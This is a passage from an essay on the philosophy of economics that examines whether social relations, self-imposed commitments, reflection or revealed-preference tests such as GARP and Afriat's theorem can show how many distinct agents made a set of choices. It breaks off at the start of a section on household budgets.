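Davis thinks such a theory is no longer about real individuals. In his reply to Bouvier, he argues that we can be confident a term refers to something in the world only if we can say what distinguishes one such thing from another and what makes it the same thing later. An abstract individual that could equally be a person, a group, an animal or a computer fails the first requirement, so the concept "floats free of the world it is meant to describe".

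Ross answers that nobody tells physicists to stop modelling fields and go back to generalising about rocks and tables. He calls the view that scientists should study only what we ordinarily observe "normative phenomenalism", and he thinks critics apply it only to economics. Economists already use many abstractions with familiar names. If a woman earns a salary of 40,000 and her savings grow by 5,000, her income in the economist's sense is 45,000, because that is the most she could have spent without ending the year poorer than she began. Nobody concludes that economists should stop using the concept of income or equate it with salary. Ross thinks that agents, too, can be legitimate theoretical objects without being people.

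He is right that abstractness is no objection. But Davis's complaint is that the theory does not specify which things it is about, and pointing out that fields are abstract too doesn't answer that. A better answer is that the complaint holds only for a model that nobody has yet applied. Once an economist says that label 1 stands for the hotel by the pier and label 2 for the one by the lighthouse, the model refers to two real hotels. It refers to them because the economist has identified them by location, not by their utility functions.

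Ross turns from agents to people when he considers what economics is for. He holds that economics is ultimately justified by helping to make human beings materially better off, and that economists who judge policies should consider the welfare of particular people. On his account, one human being may resemble a series of agents over a lifetime. An economist who wants to know whether a policy has made someone better off therefore has to follow the human being, even after one agent has replaced another in the model.

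## Can reflection or social interaction mark out individuals instead?

An economist who wants to follow human beings, not just agents in a model, needs some way to tell them apart. Davis has looked for one in people's relations with each other and in their ability to reflect on themselves. We should test his proposals as we tested preferences, by asking whether we can use them without already knowing which individuals there are.

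### Internalist and externalist accounts

Davis contrasts internalist accounts, which consider only an individual's own characteristics, with externalist ones, which define individuals by their relations to others. In his 2008 paper, he counts theories of social preferences as internalist, along with prospect theory. A woman's wish that her neighbour should prosper concerns someone else, but it is still one of her own preferences. His externalist examples include Ross's theory and Michael Bacharach's theory of team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do. Davis argues that externalist accounts distinguish individuals but have trouble explaining how those individuals persist over time.

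The classification does not determine which accounts are circular. A person's body is one of her own characteristics, and Davis later allowed that bodies can distinguish decision-makers without circularity. An account that uses relations can still be circular, as when we identify Ann only as the person who buys from Ben, and Ben only as the person who sells to Ann.

Davis argues that if an externalist account gives society too small a role, a person may break up into several selves, and if it gives society too large a role, she may disappear into a group. He illustrates the second danger with the anthropologist Joseph Dumit's study of brain scanning. Researchers scan a sample of people, adjust for differences such as brain size, and combine the results into a "normal" brain with which they compare patients. On this approach, a healthy individual is a member of a class. But the researchers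 had to scan people one at a time before they could average the scans, and comparing a patient with the average can show whether that patient is typical but not how many patients there are.

### Imposing a commitment on oneself

Davis's own proposal concerns people whose behaviour we can explain only by taking their social relations into account. *The conception of the socially embedded individual* (Davis, 2008) treats this view of the individual as one of the main differences between social economics and the mainstream. A difficulty is that if a group explains what its members do, perhaps the group is the agent.

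Davis (2004), in *Complex Economic Systems*, considers the smallest possible group, a buyer and a seller. The economist Alan Kirman had analysed 237,162 transactions made at the Marseille fish market between 1988 and 1991. Some buyers moved from seller to seller, while others nearly always went to the same one. Loyal buyers paid more but made higher profits when they resold the fish, because sellers gave them priority.

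To explain this loyalty, Davis draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of two people going for a walk together. They share a goal and both know it, so each has a commitment to the other, even if one of them would now rather go home. Davis then argues as follows:

1. When a buyer says "we will trade tomorrow", she binds herself to whatever others take this to imply.
2. She says it intentionally, and therefore voluntarily.
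3. She has therefore imposed the commitment on herself.
4. Other people can impose commitments on her, but only she can "self-impose" them.
5. She is therefore a distinct individual, despite her tie to the seller.

We can restate this as a criterion of identity: x is y if and only if x can self-impose a commitment on y. If "self-impose" means "impose on oneself", the condition already requires that x is y, so the criterion is uninformative. If it means only "bind by forming and expressing an intention", the criterion is informative but false. Someone with power of attorney can bind another person by signing a contract. Ann can also promise that she and Ben will come to dinner, and Ben may then feel as committed as she does.

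Having the capacity to self-impose does not distinguish people either, since most adults have it. Davis also uses this capacity to re-identify traders over time, provided that loyalty does not become a mere habit. But Ann and Ben are not the same trader just because Ann has this capacity today and Ben has it tomorrow.

Economists often prove that a market has an equilibrium by showing that some function f has a fixed point, a point x* for which f(x*) = x*. Davis supports his argument by likening f to a process of change in a person, and x* to a characteristic that refers to itself and survives the change. But these proofs show only that at least one fixed point exists. For example, the function f(x) = x³ maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself and has three fixed points, −1, 0 and 1. We also have to tell the numbers apart before we can say which ones the function leaves unchanged.

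### The 2005 exchange

Davis first argued from self-imposition in his 2003 book. The journal *Ethics and Economics* published a set of reviews of the book in 2005, with replies by Davis. Luchini and Teschl ask who the self is that the individual imposes on. They think that people must already be distinct to self-impose, and that Davis therefore assumes distinct individuals just as orthodox economists do.

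They also doubt that we can tell when people use this capacity. A child who reluctantly tidies his room on his parents' orders might be said to impose the task on himself, since he could have refused and let the row continue. By that standard, people impose everything they do on themselves. Davis had earlier refused to distinguish people by their abilities, partly because natural abilities are hard to separate from acquired ones. Luchini and Teschl see the same problem with this capacity, since Davis thinks institutions can strengthen or weaken it.

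Davis answers that they have his argument "precisely backwards". He begins with social groups, whose members are presumably not distinct agents. We then observe members imposing shared intentions on themselves. Only distinct individuals could do this, so we can infer that the members are distinct.

This inference is valid, but it makes self-imposition evidence that individuals are distinct and doesn't explain what makes them distinct. Two sets of footprints on a beach may show that two people walked there, but the footprints didn't make them two people. In 2004, Davis made the stronger claim that loyal traders are distinct "specifically in virtue of their relationships to others". His reply to Luchini and Teschl does not support that claim. It is at least as plausible that people can self-impose because they are distinct, as Luchini and Teschl had objected.

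An economist could also use the reply to argue that people are distinct, since only distinct individuals could have preferences of their own and people evidently do have them. If Davis accepts this kind of inference for self-imposition, he has no reason to reject it for preferences. He can still deny, in both cases, that the inference explains what makes individuals distinct.

Even as evidence that someone is an individual, self-imposition depends on our already being able to tell people apart. Suppose we hear a woman say "we will trade tomorrow" and see a woman arrive at the stall the next day. To conclude that she kept a commitment she had imposed on herself, we have to know that she is the woman who spoke. Davis's account of shared intentions also assumes distinct people, since each party believes that the other accepts the intention, believes that the other believes this of her, and so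 on. He adds that, strictly speaking, only individuals have intentions. A club that votes to meet every Tuesday therefore does not count as an individual that has bound itself, but only because Davis has already decided who can have intentions.

Davis concedes in the 2004 paper that speaking of individuals interacting seems to presuppose that they are distinct. His argument works better with a more modest aim, because it gives a good reason to think that people who say "we" need not merge into a single agent. A buyer can commit herself to a seller and remain a separate person, whatever makes her separate.

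The third contributor, Vinca Bigo of the University of Cambridge, also calls the argument circular in *Ontology and the Individual* (2005), because Davis does not say on what basis people are agents. Bigo's remedy starts from an ontology, a general account of what the social world is like. On this account, events do not follow strict regularities, so people have real choices unless everything happens by chance. Groups emerge from people's interactions, cannot be reduced to their members, and constrain what those members do. Bigo concludes that individuals remain distinct when they form groups.

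In *Response to Vinca Bigo*, Davis (2005) objects that Bigo asserts the circularity without explaining it and then assumes the conclusion. He agrees that individuals and groups shape each other, but says that calling groups emergent does not explain how individuals are distinct. He is right about this, since groups can emerge from the interactions of individuals only if there are individuals to interact. But the charge of circularity still stands, because Luchini and Teschl had given the explanation that Davis found missing in Bigo.

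Bigo has a better objection to the idea that individuals must act voluntarily. Someone who acts against her wishes under group pressure, or even torture, is still an individual. Davis replies that people in groups are both constrained and free, but this hardly applies to torture. He also concluded in his 2003 book that most people today cannot move freely between groups, and so fail his test for re-identification. He regarded his conception of the individual as an ideal that better institutions could bring about. But a woman who escapes from a group that controlled her is the same woman as before, whether or not she could have passed the test while in the group. Davis ought to want this result, since he tells Bigo that how we see individuals is a matter of human rights, particularly for the poor and vulnerable.

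### Reflecting on one's own preferences

Davis's later books rely more on reflection. In 2011, he defended "bounded individuality", which is meant to keep the individual from fragmenting into multiple selves or dissolving into society. *John B. Davis' Identity, Capabilities, and Changing Economics*, a review of his 2024 book, describes two capacities that he thinks the standard theory neglects. People are reflexive, because they can examine their preferences and aspire to better ones. They are also adaptive, because they adjust to their circumstances, however bad, and may acquire "bad preferences" as a result. For example, a tourist may decide to learn to enjoy the mountains, while someone who can never afford a holiday may stop wanting one.

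These capacities help explain how one person can have different preferences at different times. The tourist's new ranking developed out of the old one through her own efforts, so we don't have to say that a new agent has replaced her. But this explanation again relies on the word "own". If Ann considers Ben's love of the sea and finds it foolish, she isn't reflecting on herself.

If we remove the possessive, as Shoemaker did for memory, and say that reflection occurs whenever an assessment of a preference causes that preference to change, our definition also covers persuasion. Ann might talk Ben out of his love of the sea, and her assessment would then have changed his preference. To exclude this case, we have to say that the assessment and the preference belong to the same person, or else describe a more specific causal connection between them.

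### How selves form

Ross starts below the level of the person, with groups of neurons that he regards as economic agents. The selves that Ross thinks people develop through storytelling are roughly personalities, and nobody is born with one. A self develops through several pressures:

- The agents within a body have to coordinate with one another, because they depend on its survival.
- The person they make up has to coordinate with other people, who will avoid her if they cannot predict what she will do.
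- She cannot keep her dealings with different people separate. If she cheats a stranger, her regular fish seller may be watching.
- She therefore does better if she tells a fairly consistent story about herself, and other people reward her for keeping to it.

Stable selves make social life more predictable, and social life in turn keeps selves stable.

Ross (2012), in *The Evolution of Individualistic Norms*, adds an economic reason for selves to differ. People who copy one another waste information. Suppose ten buyers have each inspected different crates of fish. If the first two choose a bad stall and the other eight follow them, nobody benefits from what those eight know. Ross argues that societies with specialised labour therefore encourage people to develop distinctive skills and outlooks, as long as others can still understand them. He concludes that distinctive individuality is an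 achievement rather than a biological default.

This explains why people differ from one another, which is not the same as explaining why there is more than one of them. Ross discusses the historian Colin Morris, who dated an important stage in the European discovery of the individual to between 1050 and 1200. Even if Morris was right, a tax collector in the year 1000 could have counted the people in a village. Two villagers would still have been separate people even if they had told the same story about themselves.

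Davis thinks Ross's account avoids circularity because it is externalist. But he finds it unclear why games between parts of a brain should lead to one story about the whole person rather than several about the parts. He also finds it unclear what happens when someone's life changes so much that her story breaks off, though he suggests that inherited conventions of storytelling might hold it together.

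Ross's 2012 paper describes such conventions. Societies let people drastically revise their stories after certain recognised events, such as marriage, religious conversion and recovery from addiction. This narrows the second gap, but a conversion story is true only if the convert is the person who used to be an unbeliever, and the convention cannot make them the same person.

Ross notices a possible circle. A game needs players with utility functions, so if games produce selves, those selves cannot have been the original players. He answers that the first players are biological individuals, which he distinguishes by barriers to the transmission of genetic information. These organisms play games with one another, and some develop into people with new utility functions. This avoids the circle because we can count human organisms before any of them has a self, but it also means that the organisms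 make the selves countable, rather than the games.

In one of Ross's examples, a photographer from Texas drives into a Masai herder's cow. Neither man knows what the other wants, so they have to find out before they can settle who will pay, and both change a little in the process. Ross calls the two agents i and j before they meet and a and b afterward. Because their utility functions have changed, a and b are strictly new agents. Yet Ross says his approach would make no sense unless i and j cared differently about a and b. The photographer has to care about the man he will become differently from how he cares about the future herder. Their preferences alone may not show which later agent is which, since each man may have picked up some of the other's tastes. We know that a is the photographer because we have followed one human being through the encounter.

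### Relations and the parties to them

Relations can sometimes help, even if they need distinct parties. If someone is sitting opposite someone, there must be at least two people, because nobody can sit opposite herself. We can know this without knowing who they are or how they differ.

A relation can mark out individuals only if nobody can have it to herself, and playing a coordination game doesn't meet this condition. In Ross's theory, parts of Ann play such games with one another, just as Ann plays them with Ben, and the payoffs could be the same in both cases. We also can't find the boundaries between people by grouping the parts that coordinate best, because we might then count a married couple who cooperate smoothly for years as one person, and a smoker in constant conflict with herself over quitting as two.

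Davis also considers whether the parts of one person might play games with the parts of other people, in which case we would not need to speak of whole persons. He explains that on Ross's view the parts of a person give priority to one another because they share a body and need it to survive. Interaction may therefore explain how the parts of Ann's brain come to act together as one person, but we know which parts are hers because they are in her body.

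## Can consistent choices show that one agent made them?

Suppose an economist finds a box of receipts with no names on them, each listing the prices of some goods and the amounts bought. Economists have an exact test of whether a single utility function could explain a set of purchases. If passing the test also showed that a single agent had made the purchases, the economist could tell agents apart without first telling their bodies apart.

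### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

Write pₜ for the prices on receipt t and qₜ for the bundle of goods bought. Then pₜ·qₛ is what the bundle on receipt s would have cost at the prices on receipt t. A buyer directly reveals a preference for qₜ over qₛ if pₜ·qₜ ≥ pₜ·qₛ, because she could have had qₛ for no more than she spent. She reveals it strictly if pₜ·qₜ > pₜ·qₛ, because she could have had qₛ and some money left over. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, set out the axioms that economists build on this idea, including these two:

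- The weak axiom: if one receipt directly reveals a preference for a bundle over a different one, no receipt directly reveals the opposite preference.
- The generalised axiom, or GARP: if a receipt or a chain of receipts reveals a preference for one bundle over another, no receipt strictly reveals the opposite preference.

The weak axiom, which Samuelson proposed in 1938, compares bundles two at a time and does not allow the buyer to be indifferent between them. GARP, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982, allows indifference and follows chains of comparisons of any length.

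Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse holds too. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem as the equivalence of four claims about a finite set of receipts:

1. Some preference ordering rationalises the receipts, and for every bundle it ranks some bundle nearby as better.
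2. The receipts satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) for every pair of receipts s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the receipts.

Claim 1 needs its second condition because a constant utility function would fit any receipts. We can read uₜ in claim 3 as the utility of bundle qₜ, and λₜ as the value to the buyer of a little more money. Given such numbers, we can define the utility of any bundle q as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(q − qₜ) across all the receipts. This gives a utility function of the kind claim 4 requires.

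To apply the test, an economist proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair of receipts, work out what each bundle would have cost at the other's prices.
2. Note every case in which the buyer could have afforded the other bundle, and whether it would have been cheaper.
3. Join these cases into chains.
4. Look for a chain that returns to its starting point and contains at least one strict preference. If there is one, no increasing utility function fits the receipts. Otherwise one does.

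### Ann and Bob go shopping

Ann likes to consume two units of y with each unit of x, and Bob likes two units of x with each unit of y. Neither has any use for extra units of just one good. On Monday they shop in different towns, each with 10 to spend.

| Monday | Price of x | Price of y | Bundle (x, y) | Spent | Cost of the other's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
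| Ann | 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

The two receipts are inconsistent if we treat them as one chooser's. Bob's receipt reveals a strict preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4), and Ann's reveals the reverse. Afriat's inequalities show the same contradiction. They require u_A ≤ u_B − 2λ_B and u_B ≤ u_A − 2λ_A, where A stands for Ann's receipt and B for Bob's. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_A + λ_B), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

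On Tuesday Ann and Bob exchange towns and take 8 each.

| Tuesday | Price of x | Price of y | Bundle (x, y) | Spent | Cost of the other's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | (2, 4) | 8 | 10 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | (4, 2) | 8 | 10 |

Neither buyer could have afforded what the other bought, so neither receipt shows a preference between the two bundles, and the pair passes the consistency test. A simple utility function, the product xy, even fits both receipts. Someone who maximises xy always spends half her money on each good, so with 8 to spend she would buy (2, 4) in the first town and (4, 2) in the second.

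Ann and Bob each want the same things on Tuesday as on Monday, and each buys the same bundle on both days. They look like two agents on Monday and one on Tuesday because the prices and budgets they faced were different.

Suppose that on Wednesday both goods cost 1 everywhere and Ann and Bob each have 6 to spend. Ann again buys (2, 4) and Bob (4, 2), and each could exactly have afforded the other's bundle. The receipts violate the weak axiom but satisfy GARP, since one person who was indifferent between the bundles could have bought either. GARP can never fail when all the receipts show the same prices, because each bundle in a chain of revealed preferences costs no more than the one before it, so the chain cannot return to a bundle that costs more. If one customer in a shop buys only nappies and another buys only whisky at the same prices that morning, GARP cannot rule out that one person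 made both purchases.

### Assigning the receipts

Economists normally apply Afriat's theorem to the purchases of a single consumer they have already identified, but the theorem contains no condition about who bought what. Erasing or shuffling the names on a set of receipts would not change the result of the test. If one agent with stable preferences bought everything, and always bought the best bundle available, the receipts will pass the test. But to infer that receipts came from one agent because they pass would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent that Davis described.

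A failure is more informative because it shows that no single agent with stable preferences made all the purchases without error. We might therefore use the test to sort unnamed receipts, grouping only those that pass together. Suppose we have the four receipts from Monday and Tuesday and know that there were two shoppers. Only the two Monday receipts conflict, so we have to assign them to different shoppers. Each Tuesday receipt can go with either Monday receipt, so four groupings pass.

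| One shopper | The other shopper |
|---|---|
| Ann's Monday, Ann's Tuesday | Bob's Monday, Bob's Tuesday |
| Ann's Monday, Bob's Tuesday | Bob's Monday, Ann's Tuesday |
| Ann's Monday, both Tuesdays | Bob's Monday |
| Ann's Monday | Bob's Monday, both Tuesdays |

Only the top row is correct, but the prices and quantities give no reason to prefer it. Choosing it because each shopper then buys the same bundle twice assumes that people buy goods in fixed proportions, which Ann and Bob do but someone who maximises xy does not.

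Researchers assign choices to agents using information from outside the test. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025) develops a method for measuring how much consumers' preferences differ and applies it to supermarket records. Each purchase in the data already belongs to a numbered household, and the method assumes that every household's preferences stay fixed. Seror can therefore test which households could share a utility function without having to solve the harder problem of working out which purchases belong to the same household.

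### Removing an inconsistency

The economist with the box of receipts can remove any inconsistency by dividing the receipts among more agents. In the extreme case, each receipt gets its own agent, and a single purchase cannot contradict itself. If we may add agents whenever we find a contradiction, no set of choices could count against the claim that consistent agents made them.

Far fewer agents than this will usually do. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider someone who picks exactly one option from every possible menu drawn from N options. They prove that N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain the choices, in the sense that each choice is the best available one by at least one of the orderings. The proof has three steps:

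1. Take any option b that the chooser does not pick from the full menu. For each other option a, write down an ordering with a at the top and b second. This gives N − 1 orderings.
2. Whenever the chooser picks some option a other than b, the ordering with a at the top explains it.
3. Whenever the chooser picks b, the menu was not the full one, so some option was missing. In the ordering with that option at the top, b is the best of those that remain.

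With three holidays, two orderings are enough to account for any set of choices. Suppose someone chooses the sea when all three are available, but when only two are available, chooses the mountains over the sea, home over the mountains, and the sea over home. No single ordering fits these choices. But if one ordering ranks the sea first, home second and the mountains third, and the other is the reverse, each of the four choices is best by one of them. There are twenty-four ways to choose from the four menus with at least two holidays. Six fit a single ordering, and two agents could account for any of the other eighteen.

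With ten holidays there are 1,013 such menus, and nine agents could account for any pattern of choice among them. If the choice from the same menu can also vary from day to day, ten agents are enough, each with a different favourite. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero. So if two orderings explained the choices from all 1,013 menus, that would be a striking regularity, but it need not mean that two people made the choices.

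One of their examples is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two orderings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But an obvious explanation is a single diner who takes the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with a steak. Another example is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With N slices, the smallest number of orderings that explains this is log₂N, rounded up, so the guest would be three agents with eight slices and ten with a thousand. With enough candidates, a voter who always picks the median one would be nearly as many agents as there are candidates.

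The guest with the cake is one polite person. We can make the guest's choices consistent without adding agents if we describe the outcomes more fully, so that taking the largest slice becomes "taking the largest slice and looking greedy". The philosopher John Broome has made a parallel point about transitivity. If we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, no choices are intransitive, since staying at home when one could have gone to the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home when one could have gone to the sea. Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An economist who wants to divide choices between agents similarly needs a reason for the division besides removing a contradiction.

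Kalai and colleagues make a related concession about the diner: the explanation with two orderings is attractive partly because there are only two, and partly because a simple rule determines when each applies. If such a rule assigned Mondays to one agent and Tuesdays to another, we could test it on next week's receipts, but we would still have to ask whether it described two people or one person with a weekly routine.

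A contradiction can also disappear if the receipts omit a good. According to *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022), data that omit the demand for one good can never rule out a single utility function. A supermarket's records, for example, omit rent, fuel and nearly everything else people buy. Suppose that Ann and Bob's Monday receipts left out a third good, priced at 1 in both towns, and that Bob bought three units of it while Ann bought none. Bob's whole bundle would then have cost 11 at Ann's prices. She had only 10, so her receipt would no longer reveal a preference for her bundle over his, and there would be no contradiction.

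An economist can also keep a single agent and attribute the failure to error. Afriat's efficiency index measures how large the error would have to be. We count a bundle as available only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and find the largest e at which no contradiction remains. For the Monday receipts the index is 0.8, because each alternative cost 8 when the buyer spent 10. Varian suggested tolerating values of 0.95 or more. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that economists can describe the same violation as a change in preferences or as wasted money, and favours the second description because they can observe costs but not preferences.

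Whether any money was wasted in this sense depends on how many people were shopping. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes a "money pump" index, the amount that a trader could extract from someone who violates GARP. For the Monday receipts, it is 4 out of a total of 20. If one person made both purchases, she could have saved 4 by buying the same two bundles in the opposite towns, so she could fairly be called inconsistent. If Ann and Bob made them, neither was inconsistent, although they could have saved 4 by shopping for each other. The index measures the loss correctly in both cases, but only someone who knows who the shoppers were can tell whether anyone made a mistake, and who made it.

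Allowing two agents does not always remove a contradiction if we also restrict how they behave. *The collective model of household consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005) studies couples who bargain over their purchases and make every change that would benefit them both. The economist sees only the household's total purchases. Any two receipts fit such a couple, because one partner might have consumed everything on the first and the other everything on the second. If there are only two goods, x and y, any number of receipts will fit, because one partner might consume all of x and the other all of y. To rule out a couple, an economist therefore needs at least three goods and three receipts, as in this example.

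| Receipt | Prices | Bundle | Spent | Cost of the other two bundles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 1) | 45 | 43 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 8) | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | (1, 5, 2) | (1, 8, 2) | 45 | 43 |

Cherchye and colleagues show that if a couple had made the purchases on the first two receipts, each partner would prefer one of those bundles to the third. But at the prices on receipt 3, they could have bought both bundles for 43, which would have pleased both partners and left them with money to spare. So no couple of this kind made all three purchases. This result improves on splitting receipts at will because it shows that a claim about two agents can be wrong. But it doesn't identify the agents. Three people taking turns could have produced the same receipts, and the economist has to know beforehand that all the receipts came from one household.

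### How often the test is wrong

Even if a test cannot prove anything about the number of agents, its result might be good evidence. A doctor can use a blood test that is sometimes wrong if its error rates are known. The test for a single agent could wrongly fail the choices of one person or wrongly pass the choices of several.

Individual people often violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Andreoni and colleagues review experiments in which researchers offered people choices from a series of budgets. Reinhard Sippel gave subjects ten budgets and eight goods, all of which they had to consume during the experiment, and 57 per cent violated GARP. In a study with five budgets and six varieties of orange juice, 30 per cent did. Most violations were small. When a third experimenter ignored violations with an efficiency index above 0.95, fewer than 4 per cent of students and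 magazine readers failed. Even very drunk adults were fairly consistent. Second-graders choosing between crisps and juice were less consistent than sixth-graders, who were about as consistent as college students.

Consistency also varies with social position. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) found in a large experiment that people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This is another reason not to define a single agent by consistency, since rich households would then contain single agents more often than poor ones. Consistency much more plausibly measures how well people make decisions.

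The opposite error is harder to study, because researchers need choices they know came from different sources. One approach starts from Becker's 1962 model, in which consumers have no preferences and choose at random, with equal probability, from the bundles that exactly use up their budget. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that compare real choices with this random behaviour. Stephen Bronars used the comparison to measure a test's power as the probability that random choices would violate GARP.

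We can calculate this probability for Ann and Bob's budgets. On Tuesday the buyer in the first town can buy anything from 0 to 4 units of x. Her bundle will cost less than 8 in the other town only if she buys more than 8/3 units, which happens one time in three if she chooses at random. The probability is the same for the other buyer. A violation requires both bundles to be cheaper in the other town, so its probability is 1/9. Random shoppers would therefore pass as a single rational consumer eight times out of nine, so the fact that Ann and Bob passed is little evidence that one agent made their choices.

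The average purchases of random shoppers look even more like those of a rational agent. With two goods, Becker's consumers spend half their money on each good on average, whatever the prices. A single consumer maximizing the utility function xy, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods, would buy exactly the same amounts. An economist who saw only the averages would therefore see perfectly consistent choices, even though none of the shoppers had any preferences.

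A comparison with random choices still doesn't measure how often the choices of several real people would pass as one person's. To measure this, Andreoni and colleagues constructed artificial subjects by taking the choice on each budget from a randomly selected participant. They did this for an experiment on sharing money with another person and for one on gambles, where subjects traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. In a variation, they gave more weight to participants who had chosen similarly on the other budgets. The table gives the percentage of cases that violated GARP.

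| Whose choices | Sharing money | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| One real person | 9 | 44 |
| Real choices combined at random | 77 | 75 |
| Real choices combined mostly from similar people | 36 | 49 |
| Random choices | 75 | 91 |

Passing the test is therefore some evidence that one person made the choices. Suppose half the records in a file each came from one person, and the other half combined different people's choices at random. If a record from the sharing experiment passed, the probability that it came from one person would be 91/(91 + 23), or about 80 per cent. For the gambling experiment it would be 56/(56 + 25), or about 69 per cent. But if only one record in ten came from one person, a pass in the gambling experiment would raise the probability from 10 per cent to only about 20 per cent.

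These calculations require error rates, which the researchers could estimate only because they knew who had made each choice. A laboratory can calibrate a test on known cases and then use it on unknown ones, so this isn't viciously circular. But the error rates depend heavily on the budgets and on the people. In the gambling experiment, for example, the combined choices of similar people failed the test only slightly more often than one person's. The test therefore works worst on agents who want nearly the same things, which is where we most need it.

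Error rates are worse outside the laboratory. Seror used 26 months of grocery purchases by 480 American households. Samples pooled from two households passed GARP with an average probability of 0.99, although only 7 per cent of pairs had no conflicting purchases. He then sorted the whole population into groups, requiring all the purchases within a group to fit one utility function. Under this stricter test, two households landed in the same group only 37 per cent of the time on average. Comparing many households at once can therefore reveal differences that pairwise comparison misses. However, the grouping depends on the sorting rule, and Seror warns against treating a particular pair's result as a measure of the distance between their preferences.

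A whole nation's consumption can also satisfy GARP. Andreoni and colleagues report one study that found 27 years of aggregate consumption broadly consistent with it, and another that found the same for nearly all groups of similar households. One reason is that incomes tend to grow while relative prices change little. If each year's budget allows everything that last year's did and more, nobody can reveal a preference for an earlier bundle over a later one, so no contradiction can arise. Such consistency therefore mostly reflects economic growth and is weak evidence of a single national agent.

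In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof to deal with low power. Their test assumes that a consumer chooses at random unless the data show that she comes close to maximising utility. This keeps economists from calling someone rational merely because the budgets made the test easy to pass, but it would not keep them from mistaking Ann and Bob for one person, since both are perfectly rational.

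### Preferences as mental states

All these difficulties arise when we try to identify agents from choices alone. Perhaps the mistake is to treat a preference as a pattern of choices. On a behaviourist view, saying that someone prefers the sea only summarises what she chooses or would choose. On a mentalist view, a preference is a state of mind that helps cause her choices, and the choices are evidence of it.

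A strict behaviourist who has only Tuesday's receipts can summarise them with the function xy, but has no basis for saying that the summary describes nobody. A mentalist can say that it is false of both shoppers, because nothing in Ann's mind or Bob's favours a large product of x and y. Similarly, a mentalist can deny that the polite guest is three agents, because the guest doesn't switch between three states of mind when choosing cake. For a mentalist, then, how choices are divided between agents is a matter of fact, and an economist can get it wrong even when every agent on the list is consistent.

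It is much less clear that mentalism helps us find the right division. We can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believes. In an example from Guala, Tony prefers the restaurant Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed.

If Tony goes to Vesuvio on Monday and to Bella Napoli on Tuesday, a record of his choices looks inconsistent. Two agents would explain it, but so would one man who heard on Tuesday that Vesuvio was closed. We could decide between these explanations by asking him what he had heard, but we would first have to identify him as the man who went out on both evenings.

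Mentalists might reply that a good theory of mental states will also settle whose they are. Many philosophers are functionalists, who identify a mental state by what it does. Dietrich and List, whom Guala quotes, describe mental states as "states that play a certain role for an agent", and preferences as states that motivate the agent's actions. Even if this definition describes preferences well, we cannot use it to find out which agents there are, because it mentions the agent whose actions the preference motivates. We could replace "the agent's actions" with "the movements of one body", but then we would be relying on bodies again.

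Guala rejects both views because he regards preferences as dispositions that can work in different ways. In another of his examples, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he had a gut reaction. The second time, he remembered the illness and decided against it. By the third, refusing had become a habit. Guala says Tony had a single preference throughout, although a different psychological process produced each refusal.

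If he is right, we can't group choices by looking for a common mechanism. Tony's three refusals don't share one, while two strangers with the same habit might refuse pepperoni by the same mechanism. Tony's refusals are connected by their history, since all three go back to one bout of food poisoning. But a friend's refusal might go back to it too, if Tony told him about the illness. A mentalist still has to say how the causal route through Tony's memory and habits differs from the route through a conversation.

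## Can the number of agents be counted from choice data?

Economists who study households have come closest to an independent test for the number of agents. They examine whether a household's purchases fit a single utility function and, if not, how they depart from one. Under certain assumptions, the size of the departure sets a minimum number of decision-makers.

### The Slutsky matrix

Suppose the price of tea rises slightly, and we give a consumer just enough extra money to go on buying what she bought before. She will probably buy less tea and more coffee. The Slutsky matrix, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, records such changes for every pair of goods. Its entry for good i and price j is

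Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m

where xᵢ is the amount of good i she buys, pⱼ is the price of good j and m is her total spending. The first term is the effect of the price rise alone. The second is the effect of the compensation, which is larger the more of good j she was buying.

If she maximises one utility function, the matrix is symmetric. Raising the price of tea by a penny increases her purchases of coffee by exactly as much as raising the price of coffee by a penny increases her purchases of tea. Let e(p, u) be the least she can spend at prices p to reach utility u. If she buys four packets of tea and the price rises by a penny, reaching the same utility costs her about four pence more. So the derivative of e with respect to a good's price is the amount of that good she buys. The effect of the price of tea on her purchases of coffee is therefore the second derivative of e with respect to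 the prices of coffee and tea, and the order of differentiation makes no difference.

This argument requires one function e and one level of utility u. A household whose members want different things may have neither.

### Two people with one budget

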